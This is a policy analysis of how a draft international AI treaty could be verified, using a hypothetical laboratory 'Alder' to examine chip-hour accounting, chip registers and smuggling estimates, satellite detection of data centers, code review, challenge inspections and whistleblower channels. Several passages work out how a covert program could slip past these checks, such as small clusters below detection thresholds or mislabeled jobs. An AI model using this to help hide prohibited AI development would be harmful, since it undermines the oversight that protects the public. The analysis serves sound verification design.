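A prohibited run of 10^24 operations would use almost 10% of the chip-hours available from Alder's 10,000 chips in one month. A run of 10^23 would use about 1%, and one of 10^22 about 0.1%. An account accurate to within 3% could therefore rule out the largest of these runs, but not the other two. The gap of 0.2 million hours is within that margin. At a site with 100,000 chips, a run of 10^24 operations would use only about 1% of the month's chip-hours, so an equally accurate account could miss it.

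Checking the accounts over a longer period helps if the errors are random. Suppose honest accounts at Alder are typically off by 0.2 million hours a month, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Over a year the errors partly cancel out, leaving a typical total of about 0.7 million. If Alder hid 0.2 million hours every month, the total would be 2.4 million, well above the typical error. But if the verifier consistently overestimates how fast Alder's code should run, the total error grows every month, just as it would if Alder were cheating.

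Treaty inspectors would have other measures besides accounting. With current methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. The technical body could therefore order slower connections at sites that only serve users, which would make unexplained hours there much less useful for training. If the body still could not tell what a site's chips were doing, the draft treaty would require the owner to switch them off. Neither measure works for an exempt laboratory like Alder, which is allowed to train models and needs fast connections to do it.

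### What observers and accounting add to each other

A mislabeled job passes every check described so far. Suppose Alder declares 300,000 chip-hours for its test of whether a model helps to build biological weapons. The chips ran for that long, the repeated segments match, and the account is in balance. But 300,000 chip-hours amount to more than 4 × 10^23 operations. An embedded observer who knows that such tests normally take a tenth of that has a reason to examine the training data.

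Without accounting, Alder could more easily hide the work's real purpose from the observer by leaving the job off the list. If every chip-hour at headquarters has to belong to a declared job, Alder has to disguise a secret project there as one of the jobs the observer may examine. Accounting would thus push a cheat at a declared site toward false labels, which observers are comparatively good at detecting.

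An observer can also investigate a gap. The meters may show that most of the missing 200,000 hours came from four rows of servers on nine nights. The observer can ask who was using those servers, look for a crashed run in the logs and question the engineers separately. If a crash explains 120,000 hours, the remaining 80,000 are enough for more than 10^23 operations, so the verifier should keep asking. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to unclear findings in steps, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation and, if necessary, a temporary shutdown of the cluster.

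### Protecting the host's secrets

To check Alder's jobs in this way, the verifier needs the models, code and training data, which are a laboratory's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose analyzing them in a small computing cluster that both sides guard. The verifier would supply and operate the computers, while Alder would control the surrounding room and everything that left it. The cluster would release only a short answer, such as whether a job matched its declaration.

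The measuring devices raise a similar fear, because a foreign power meter could contain a hidden transmitter or a means of sabotage. Both sides could agree on a simple public design, keep the devices off the internet and read their records on site. The host could take apart a random sample to check that nothing has been added. These precautions would be slow and expensive, especially if each of several million chips needed its own sensor. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

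A chip register is less sensitive than an AI model. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite the risk of attack. For military and intelligence data centers, the draft treaty allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors, which would probably make the accounts for those sites less reliable.

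### Following new chips from the factory

Under the draft treaty, monitors would track AI chips from the production of the processor and its high-bandwidth memory through packaging, testing and assembly into servers. A party would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving AI chips, and inspectors could watch the transfer. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

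The verifier could then draw up a balance for each country:

chips that should be present = chips made or imported − chips exported − chips certified as destroyed

If the declared sites hold fewer chips than this, after allowing for the small clusters that the treaty exempts, some chips are missing. If tracking had begun before Alder's third team bought its chips through another company, the purchase would have appeared as a transfer, and someone would have had to name a declared destination.

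This is practical because few companies can make the parts. *How to Catch a GPU* lists three producers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and only one company, ASML, that makes the machines for printing the finest circuits. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and does most of the specialized packaging. Scher and colleagues add that most AI chips probably come from two or three of its plants. If monitors could not track a plant's output, the treaty would halt production there.

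Monitors should watch the factories rather than rely on Nvidia's sales records. Nvidia has designed most AI chips so far, but China is building its own supply chain and production of other designs is growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips known as TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s. A register should also record each chip's type, because counting each TPU as one H100 would have understated this computing power by more than half.

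Inspectors would not have to check every chip on the register. If Alder had registered 10,000 chips but secretly moved 500 of them to the second city, a random check of 60 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing:

chance of finding a gap = 1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

The check works only if inspectors can tell chips apart. In written testimony to a US House of Representatives committee, Gregory Allen cites reporting that smugglers have deceived inspectors with duplicate serial numbers. Identifiers that are hard to copy would help. Even then, checking a sample from the register can show whether its entries are correct but cannot reveal chips that were left off it.

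### Chips sold before tracking began

Tracking chips from the factory misses those already sold. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of these 20.2 million chips to an owner. Of the rest, *How to Catch a GPU* attributes about 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. According to the paper, investigators could probably trace many of these too, which would leave perhaps a million with no known owner.

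These figures are less exact than they look. According to its *Changelog* (2026), Epoch AI found in April 2026 that it had overstated the holdings of "other" owners by about 1 million H100-equivalents because it had not properly subtracted chips belonging to the software company Oracle. The correction was about as large as the whole group of chips that may have no known owner. Epoch put the correction at around 5% of the total, so the 20 million are evidently H100-equivalents, not physical chips.

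Smuggled chips are the best-studied part of the gap. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. Epoch is 90% confident that the number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

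Epoch made this estimate in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total because some allegations may be false, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, ending at about 530,000. For the second method, Epoch estimated how many dealers sell banned chips in China and how many chips each one sells, which gave about 700,000.

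The two estimates agree, which is encouraging, but this is partly because they draw on some of the same cases. The first also depends heavily on a guess that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. Epoch based this guess partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

Earlier estimates were lower. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expected smuggling in 2023 to involve hundreds of chips or perhaps a few thousand (CNAS, 2023). By December 2024, it had found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s if the sellers were telling the truth (CNAS, 2025).

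| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method. Their ranges overlap so much that the rise in the central figures is, by itself, weak evidence of a real increase, and the later estimates also cover a longer period.

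Some of the evidence comes from the same kind of comparison that exposed Iraq's imports of growth medium. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. What happened to the other 50,000 has not been publicly established, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them reached China. National trade records also disagree. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it does not show which buildings they are in.

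Smuggling under export controls is an imperfect guide to cheating under a treaty. The United States was trying to keep chips out of a country that wanted them, whereas China would have promised under the treaty to register its chips. Epoch notes that selling the banned chips is legal inside China, so their owners might come forward if they could keep the chips and registering did not expose their suppliers to prosecution. Scher and colleagues also propose that governments buy chips, including broken ones, and search several years of sales records. But a government that wanted a secret reserve could leave some of the smuggled chips off its register, and the verifier would have no factory record to trace them by.

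A hidden program would not need many chips. At the speed assumed for Alder, fewer than 1,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in a month, enough for one prohibited run. If Epoch's central estimate of the number of smuggled chips is right and the verifier found 99% of them, the remaining 6,600 could complete almost seven such runs every month.

Older chips will make up a smaller share of the total over time. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, and chips usually stay in use for only a few years. Scher and colleagues still insist on finding the older chips, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. If records cannot account for those chips, the verifier has to look for where they are running, which is easier when many are in one place.

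## Finding an undeclared AI data center

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large cluster needs bulky power and cooling equipment. This equipment normally stands outdoors, where a satellite can photograph it. A small cluster can run on an ordinary building's power supply and air conditioning. Whether the verifier can find Alder's third team therefore depends largely on how many chips the team has.

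*How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, works out how conspicuous AI data centers of different sizes are, but gives no power draw for 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 70 megawatts (MW) for the chips alone and about 150 MW with servers and network switches. Newer chips do more work per watt. The computing equipment at the Virginia site described in Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* needs only 82 MW for 88,000 H100-equivalents.

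| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Typical cooling equipment | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 90 to 150 MW | Large groups of cooling towers or chillers | Other large data centers |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | Other data centers and some factories |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
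| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings |

### From 100,000 chips down to 100

A data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents has many features that satellites can photograph. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. In Virginia, the fans also show whether a building is in use, because satellites record different colors a moment apart and a turning fan leaves colored streaks in the picture. Free, low-resolution images can show cleared land and new roofs, so a verifier who keeps checking a region may well notice a site of this size months before it opens.

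The cooling equipment also shows roughly how much computing a site can support:

power for computing = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

At a Google data center in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, every fan 5.5 meters across. From these figures, its model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But the estimate depends on identifying the equipment correctly. When Epoch mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, its estimate was 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

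Epoch usually has a hint about where to look. For instance, it read that Amazon was building data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. A verifier looking for an unannounced site might have to search a whole country. Epoch estimated on November 6, 2026 that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 78%. That is three times the 15% in *How to Catch a GPU*. Epoch concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, so the computing power missing from its database is not necessarily hidden.

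A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws as much power as roughly 8,000 American homes but fits into about 2,000 square meters, so it needs an unusual amount of cooling for its size. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. Analysts can count individual cooling units at a site not much bigger than this. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* reports 17 of them on the roof of a building whose shell was still under construction, at a site with 20,000 H100-equivalents and 16 MW.

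Even a clear satellite image may not show what a building is for. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) consider satellites unlikely to distinguish an AI data center from any other kind. Infrared images may show that a data center is running, because a running data center tends to stay at about the same temperature all day. Some data centers also have no obvious cooling equipment outside, though Epoch finds this rare among modern AI sites and expects it to become rarer as chips are packed more densely.

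Electricity records have a similar limit. A utility would notice a customer that draws 10 MW day and night, but smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines do that too. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably too low because it misses many Chinese and company-owned sites. The verifier also needs the utility's cooperation, and a state running a hidden program could withhold it.

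A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents usually has long, box-shaped chillers instead of cooling towers. Hospitals and hotels have these chillers too. Only 3% of American commercial buildings have central chillers, but that is still more than 100,000 buildings. The data center's steady 1 MW load could also be that of a cold-storage warehouse or a telephone exchange. A verifier could use either sign to check a building already under suspicion, but searching a whole country for them would turn up too many candidates.

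A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-meter shipping container. It draws as much power as a medium-sized business and needs two to six cooling units of a type found in 43% of American commercial buildings. Aircraft and drones can take more detailed pictures than satellites, but they too can photograph only the outside, and they need permission to fly over. Intercepted communications help little, because the heaviest traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the building. Vibration and noise sensors have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspected site but not search for unknown ones.

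### Clymer's satellite classifier

The claim that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 MW rests on one piece of open research, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), which tested how well a classifier could recognize data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the classifier found every facility above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one of the smallest was a university cluster.

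This fits what one would expect from the cooling equipment, but it doesn't establish a limit at 10 MW. The sample contained no data centers between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it doesn't show whether the classifier would have succeeded at 5 MW. Four misses are also a small sample. A classifier that could find half of all small data centers would miss four in a row one time in 16.

The perfect score above 10 MW is hard to interpret as well, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger facilities Clymer tested. If the classifier found all *n* of them, the highest miss rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is:

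highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 26% with ten facilities and 3% with a hundred. They also do not report how often the classifier mistook an ordinary building for a data center. This matters in a national search because a false alarm rate of 1% among a million buildings would produce 10,000 wrong candidates.

A different classifier, sharper images or a skilled analyst might find smaller sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research does not reflect. They therefore treat Clymer's result as evidence that 10 MW sites can be detected, but do not claim that smaller ones are undetectable.

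Their figures also assume that the owner is not trying to hide the site. If the owner is, they conclude, a verifier cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They consider a site at the upper end difficult to conceal but give no probability, and they describe the whole question as under-investigated. The number of untraced chips limits the size of a hidden cluster, but not tightly enough to exclude one of 100,000. *Introducing Plan A* reports a forecasting group's more optimistic estimate that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips. That would still leave about 300,000 of today's 20 million H100-equivalents untraced. The group's *Additional research for Plan A* notes substantial uncertainty in its model of covert projects.

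### Why research is harder to find than training

A hidden program needs far more computing to train a new frontier model than to develop better methods. The times below are how long each site would take to complete a training run at the speed assumed for Alder's chips, 4 × 10^14 operations per second. The draft treaty prohibits runs above 10^24 operations, and developers were using up to about 10^26 for frontier models in 2025.

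| H100-equivalents | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 4 weeks |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9 to 10 months |
| 1,000 | 4 weeks | 8 years |
| 100 | 9 to 10 months | 79 years |

A party in a hurry to build a frontier model would need at least 10,000 H100-equivalents and preferably many more, and satellites have some chance of finding a site that large. But they would probably miss a site with 1,000, which could exceed the treaty's limit in a month.

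Research can need much less computing power. The estimate Scher cites, of innovations developed on fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett listed 36 methods that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used in the main phase of training. For each method, he added up the operations in all the experiments reported in the original paper and noted the computing power of the hardware. About half of the methods could have been developed under a cap of 8 H100s. About half could also have been developed under a cap on total operations set at the amount used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019.

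One of the 36 is the Transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models. Its inventors trained every model in their 2017 paper on one machine with eight chips of the time. Together, those chips had less than a tenth of the computing power of a single H100. Eight H100s could repeat all the reported experiments in a few hours and would draw about as much electricity as a home charger for an electric car.

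Barnett counted only published experiments, so his figures leave out failed attempts and much of the later work that tested whether a method held up in larger models. He also had no data on the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The innovations therefore took more computing than his figures show. But the inventors had little reason to limit their computing. A team with only eight chips would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner, so it might need less computing than the inventors used.

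The computing requirements are also rising. Excluding the quarter of innovations that took hardly any operations to test, the number of operations per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the computing power of the hardware used roughly doubled each year. If this continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. That would make hidden research slower and more expensive, but 1,000 H100s draw only about 1 MW, which is still less than the data centers that Clymer's classifier found.

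The best reply to Barnett's finding is that a team still has to test its ideas at a larger scale, where many fail. Scher cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on how much computing power the developer uses. With eight chips, Alder's third team might therefore find many promising methods but be unable to tell which few would work at a larger scale. It is unclear how much this would slow the team, because nobody outside the leading companies knows how much a shortage of chips holds back frontier research.

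AI systems could weaken this reply if they become good at research, because they might predict more accurately which small-scale results will carry over to large models. They would also need chips to run on, in addition to those used for experiments. This would make the hidden site larger, though running a finished model takes relatively few chips.

### Reviewing training for methods of unknown origin

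A team that runs out of computing power will be tempted to use somebody else's. Suppose Alder's third team discovers a better way to update a model during training and wants to try it on 5,000 chips. The obvious place is Alder's headquarters, where the engineers could slip the method into a declared safety project. Scher's proposal targets this step.

Under the proposal, anyone who wants to train a model on a monitored cluster must submit all the code to inspectors. This requirement could cover every run or only those above a certain size. Reviewers, probably with the help of an AI system, then check each method in the code. A method passes if people knew it before the restrictions or it has no bearing on frontier AI. If Alder's new update rule meets neither condition, the inspectors can stop the run and ask where the method came from. An exempt team that had found the method itself could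 point to the earlier experiments in its logs.

To do this well, reviewers would need a good record of what developers knew when the agreement began. Published papers would not be enough, because companies keep many of their methods secret. Each company would also have to deposit a description of its unpublished methods, perhaps in encrypted form, so that reviewers could tell an old trade secret from a new discovery. Companies would dislike this. They would also have a reason to pad the deposit with untested ideas, so it should include code and results.

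Reviewers would miss some improvements. A better choice of training data may leave the code unchanged, and Scher expects such improvements to be difficult to detect. A small change to a setting, such as how fast the model learns, might look like routine tuning even if the third team spent months finding it. The review will probably work best for new algorithms, which have to appear somewhere in the code.

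The review would not catch a hidden program that has its own large cluster, but satellites and electricity records might, because of the cluster's size. A smaller hidden site could escape both checks. A site with 5,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 5 MW, which falls in the untested part of Clymer's sample, and could perform 10^24 operations in six days. The third team could test its discoveries there, and even train a prohibited model, without using a monitored cluster.

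### Challenge inspections

Satellite images may show that a building has the cooling of a data center, but someone has to go inside to find out whether it contains AI chips. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections of suspected sites.

At Alder's second city, inspectors could open the racks, identify the chips and compare their serial numbers with the register. If they found more than 16 undeclared H100-equivalents, they would have proof of a violation under the draft treaty. The visit could also clear an honest party by showing that the suspicious building was a cryptocurrency mine. Baker and colleagues expect satellite images and public information to be especially useful when combined with such inspections.

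Inspections are far too slow for a verifier to search every data center, so it needs a reason to choose one building over another. The INF Treaty initially allowed 20 short-notice inspections a year. At that rate, visiting every data center above 10 MW would take between 17 and 66 years, based on the estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Smaller sites are even more numerous.

If a research team uses only a handful of chips, its building will probably not give inspectors a reason to search. But researchers keep notes, code and records of their experiments. Scher suggests international search warrants that would cover files and computers as well as property. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve the warrants and examine secret evidence in private, so the accusing state would not have to publish it.

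The closest existing right is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Any party can demand a challenge inspection of any facility in another party's territory, and the other party has no right to refuse. Scher noted in 2026 that no party had ever used this right. Syria did not face a challenge inspection even though it had made a false declaration.

Governments' reasons for holding back from demanding inspections must partly be inferred, but the history of nuclear and missile inspections suggests several. A government that demands an inspection makes a public accusation and may have to reveal how it learned about the site. If the inspectors find nothing, as at the empty tunnels of Kumchang-ri, the accuser is embarrassed and the accused can claim to have been cleared. The accused can also demand an inspection in return, as American agencies feared during the INF negotiations,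 or withdraw from the agreement, as North Korea threatened to do in 1993. In Syria, the OPCW also had ways to investigate that did not require one government to challenge another.

All of these reasons would apply to an AI agreement between the United States and China, probably with more force, since each would suspect the other of using inspections to steal secrets. An unused right to request inspections may still deter some cheating, but only if a government planning a hidden site believes that its rival would use it. That is harder to believe after almost three decades without a single request.

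Negotiators could keep a visit request from seeming like an accusation by giving each party a fixed number of visits a year and expecting it to use them all. The INF Treaty set yearly quotas for visits to declared sites, and an AI agreement could extend the quota to any building with a large enough power supply. Negotiators could also let the treaty's technical body choose some of the sites, using the same published criteria for every country.

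Inspectors would also have to arrive quickly. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host can keep inspectors out of a site for up to 108 hours after they enter the country. Nerve agents can leave traces that last much longer, but chips leave no residue once removed, so an AI agreement would need inspectors at the site's exits within hours. A delay would matter less at a large site, because the owner would still have to explain the substation and cooling towers.

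If Alder's third team has 1,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors with the right address could count them in a day or two. They are unlikely to get that address from satellite images. A company that sold Alder the cooling equipment or network switches might have it in its delivery records, and anyone who had worked at the site would know it.

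## Whistleblowers and interviews

People who work at a hidden site know where it is and what happens inside it. Alder's third team could hide by running a few hundred chips in a rented warehouse, but it would still need people to design the experiments, buy the servers and keep them running, and any of those people could tell the verifier.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. When a site is too small to find by its power and cooling, most of the remaining evidence is in what people know, their messages and their bank accounts, which intelligence agencies have long known how to investigate. An agency could search financial records for chip rentals and unusual hiring, or talk to people close to a researcher who has dropped out of sight. Whistleblowing and intelligence gathering also exist already, unlike many of the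 technical methods.

Baker and colleagues are less confident. They count whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence as three of six possible layers of verification, but say it is unclear how well any of the three would work. A whistleblower program depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie. Intelligence is also hard for third parties to check. The two assessments are compatible, since a method can be the best available for finding a small hidden site and still fail most of the time.

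### Pasechnik and Biopreparat

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a research institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip to France. His institute belonged to Biopreparat, an organization that officially developed vaccines and other medical products. Pasechnik told British intelligence that Biopreparat was a front for developing biological weapons, which the Soviet Union had renounced when it joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s.

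Western governments had suspected a violation since 1979, when an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. But by most accounts, Pasechnik described a program about ten times as large as Western agencies had supposed, and he could describe the work inside the buildings. Scientists were developing plague bacteria resistant to antibiotics, and his own institute was working on ways to turn microbes into a fine powder that people would inhale.

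The United States and Britain raised this privately with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who eventually agreed to visits. In January 1991 American and British experts toured four Biopreparat sites, including Pasechnik's old institute. David Kelly, a British microbiologist on the team, later described the visits. At Obolensk, near Moscow, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and resisted a close look at a chamber for explosive tests. At Koltsovo in Siberia, technical staff said they were researching smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad the visitors found grinding machines, which fitted Pasechnik's account, but their hosts said the machines were for salt.

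The visitors had seen no weapons, and their hosts had an innocent explanation, however poor, for everything suspicious. The Soviet government kept denying the program, but Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. That year Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who had helped host the visitors, moved to the United States and described how the institutes had prepared to deceive them.

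Without Pasechnik, the experts would probably not have got into the buildings and would have had much less reason to doubt the story about the salt. But he came forward about 15 years after the program began, and he knew Biopreparat better than he knew the military's own laboratories, which Western inspectors never got to visit.

### How likely a report is

If each of *n* insiders has a probability *p* of reporting the program in a given year, and each decides independently, then:

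chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each insider independently has a 1% chance per year of exposing a program, one with 200 insiders has about an 87% chance of exposure within a year, and one with 20 has about an 18% chance. Over five years, the smaller program's chance rises to 63%.

Nobody has measured *p* for AI researchers, and Biopreparat suggests that 1% may be far too high for a closed state. Tens of thousands of people worked there. If only 1,000 of them at a time understood its purpose, one senior defector in 15 years is a rate of less than 0.01% per insider per year. At that rate, 200 insiders would have roughly a 1% chance of producing a report in a given year. This estimate rests on one case and a rough guess at the number of insiders, and Soviet scientists could seldom travel and had no safe way to report.

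The Manhattan Project suggests a much higher rate. Its Los Alamos laboratory was less than three years old when the war ended, but at least three people there had given its secrets to the Soviet Union. One of them, Theodore Hall, volunteered to do so at 19. Flyorov had inferred only that a secret project existed, from what journals had stopped publishing, but these three could describe how the bomb worked because their jobs were close to its design. Most of the project's workers elsewhere didn't know they were helping to build a bomb, so they had little to reveal.

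The formula also assumes that insiders decide independently, which the leaders of a hidden program would try to prevent. If they select people for loyalty, everyone's *p* is low at once. Suppose the verifier thinks it equally likely that the leaders chose 200 people carefully, so that *p* is 0.1%, or carelessly, so that it is 1.9%. The average *p* is still 1%, but the chance of a report falls from 87% to 58%, because a carefully chosen group has only an 18% chance of producing one. Fear has a similar effect, since one arrest can silence a whole team.

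Secrecy between teams reduces *n* instead. If 185 of the 200 believe they are working on a permitted project, only 15 can report the violation, and the chance of a report drops to 14%. A duty to declare chips partly makes up for this, because an electrician who has never heard of fine-tuning can still report a hall full of servers, and the verifier can check whether it is on the register.

Automated research would reduce *n* further. If AI systems replaced 15 of 20 insiders, the five who remained would have about a 5% chance of producing a report in a year. They might be technicians, guards and the officials who approved the budget. For the verifier to have an even chance of receiving a report in a year, *p* would have to be about 13% for each of the five, compared with 3.4% in the team of 20.

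### A channel that insiders could use

A verifier has little control over *n*, but it can raise *p* by making it safer and more worthwhile to report. The first requirement is a recipient outside the suspected state's control. The draft treaty's technical body would include both Americans and Chinese, so if an engineer reported a Chinese project to it, a Chinese official might read the report. The body would need a separate intake office that excludes nationals of the accused country and has contacts in places where researchers travel.

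Scher models the rest on a whistleblower program run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. The program accepts anonymous tips, and an insider who wants a reward can stay anonymous by submitting the tip through a lawyer. Anonymity is weaker in a small team, because if only five people could have written a report, all five come under suspicion. The verifier therefore has to act on a tip without revealing its source. A yearly quota of visits would help, because inspectors could visit the reported building as one of several on a routine list.

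Protection for relatives may matter more than anonymity to a potential whistleblower in a state project. The government can punish relatives who stay in the country, and a careful government will recruit people whose families live there. Scher suggests guaranteeing asylum to the whistleblower's family. The verifier would have to get the family out before sending inspectors, and that delay could give the program time to move its chips.

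The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty violation may not lead to any fine, so the parties would have to set up a fund in advance to pay rewards. The rewards would also have to be large, because AI researchers have a lot to lose. In 2024, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

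Rewards attract bad tips as well as good ones. In the 2024 fiscal year the SEC received almost 25,000 tips, more than half of them from two people. A single false report can also do enormous damage. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany in 1999, later admitted that he had made up his account of mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The United States had used that account to argue for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, although American intelligence officers had barely met him.

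A report about a hidden cluster is easier to test. The intake office should ask for details that an insider would know and other records can contradict, such as the address, the supplier of the cooling equipment and the serial numbers on a few servers. If the register places those servers in another city, inspectors have good reason to visit. The fund should pay the reward only after inspectors confirm the report, but it should cover the cost of moving the whistleblower's family before then. Baker and colleagues would also keep whistleblowing narrow in scope and confidential, which limits the harm that a malicious report can do to an honest laboratory.

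Leaders can also encourage reports. In 1973 James Schlesinger, the director of the CIA, ordered all employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter, and their answers filled almost 700 pages. Scher suggests that heads of government declare covert AI development a serious offense even when a superior has ordered it. This would help most against a ministry or company acting without the leader's knowledge, but would do little about a project the leader had approved.

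### Which reports the law protects

Ordinary American whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that these laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal, as Sayidali and colleagues explain. The draft treaty would largely remove this problem by requiring each party to prohibit restricted research. An insider would still need legal permission to tell the verifier, and current laws mostly protect reports to domestic authorities:

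| Law | Whom or what it protects | Recipients it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | US regulators and law enforcement, Congress and the employer |
| California's AI safety law | Mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks | The state attorney general, federal authorities and the employer |
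| Defend Trade Secrets Act (US) | Confidential disclosure of a trade secret to report a suspected violation of law | US federal, state and local officials, and lawyers |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Reports of breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The employer, national authorities and EU bodies; the public only under certain conditions |

None of these laws clearly protects a confidential report to a foreign government or an international verifier. The American bill would protect whistleblowers against retaliation but would not offer rewards. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed it through in late September, but it was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed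 eligibility under the California law, so it covers fewer people than its supporters first intended. It would probably not cover an engineer who trained models for Alder's third team.

The parties could make it legal for insiders to report to the verifier by naming it as a lawful recipient in their whistleblower, trade secret and official secrecy laws before the agreement takes effect. The change would mainly protect people at private companies. A government that had ordered a hidden program would probably treat a report as espionage even if it were legal, and the insider would then be safe only in another country.

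### Interviews

The verifier can also approach insiders directly. Scher proposes interviewing high-risk researchers and relevant officials about their work since the restrictions began, and notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at a facility. METR used interviews with key Anthropic employees as evidence in its 2025 review of the company's risk report.

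Interviews are most useful when several people separately answer the same checkable questions. If four engineers left Alder and said they had joined a startup, an interviewer could ask each of them where the office is, who pays for their computing and what they worked on in March. Colleagues at a real startup would mostly agree without preparation, while people with a cover story would have to rehearse it and make their answers match leases, tax records and cloud bills.

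United Nations inspectors in Iraq found that fear limits what interviews can reveal. In November 2002 the Security Council gave them the right to interview Iraqis in private and to take them and their families abroad. By early March 2003 the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, and only ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms. Some of the others wanted a witness or a tape recorder, perhaps to prove to their government that they had revealed nothing. Scientists who said that Iraq no longer had banned weapons were right, but their denials were weak evidence because frightened people would have said the same even if the weapons still existed.

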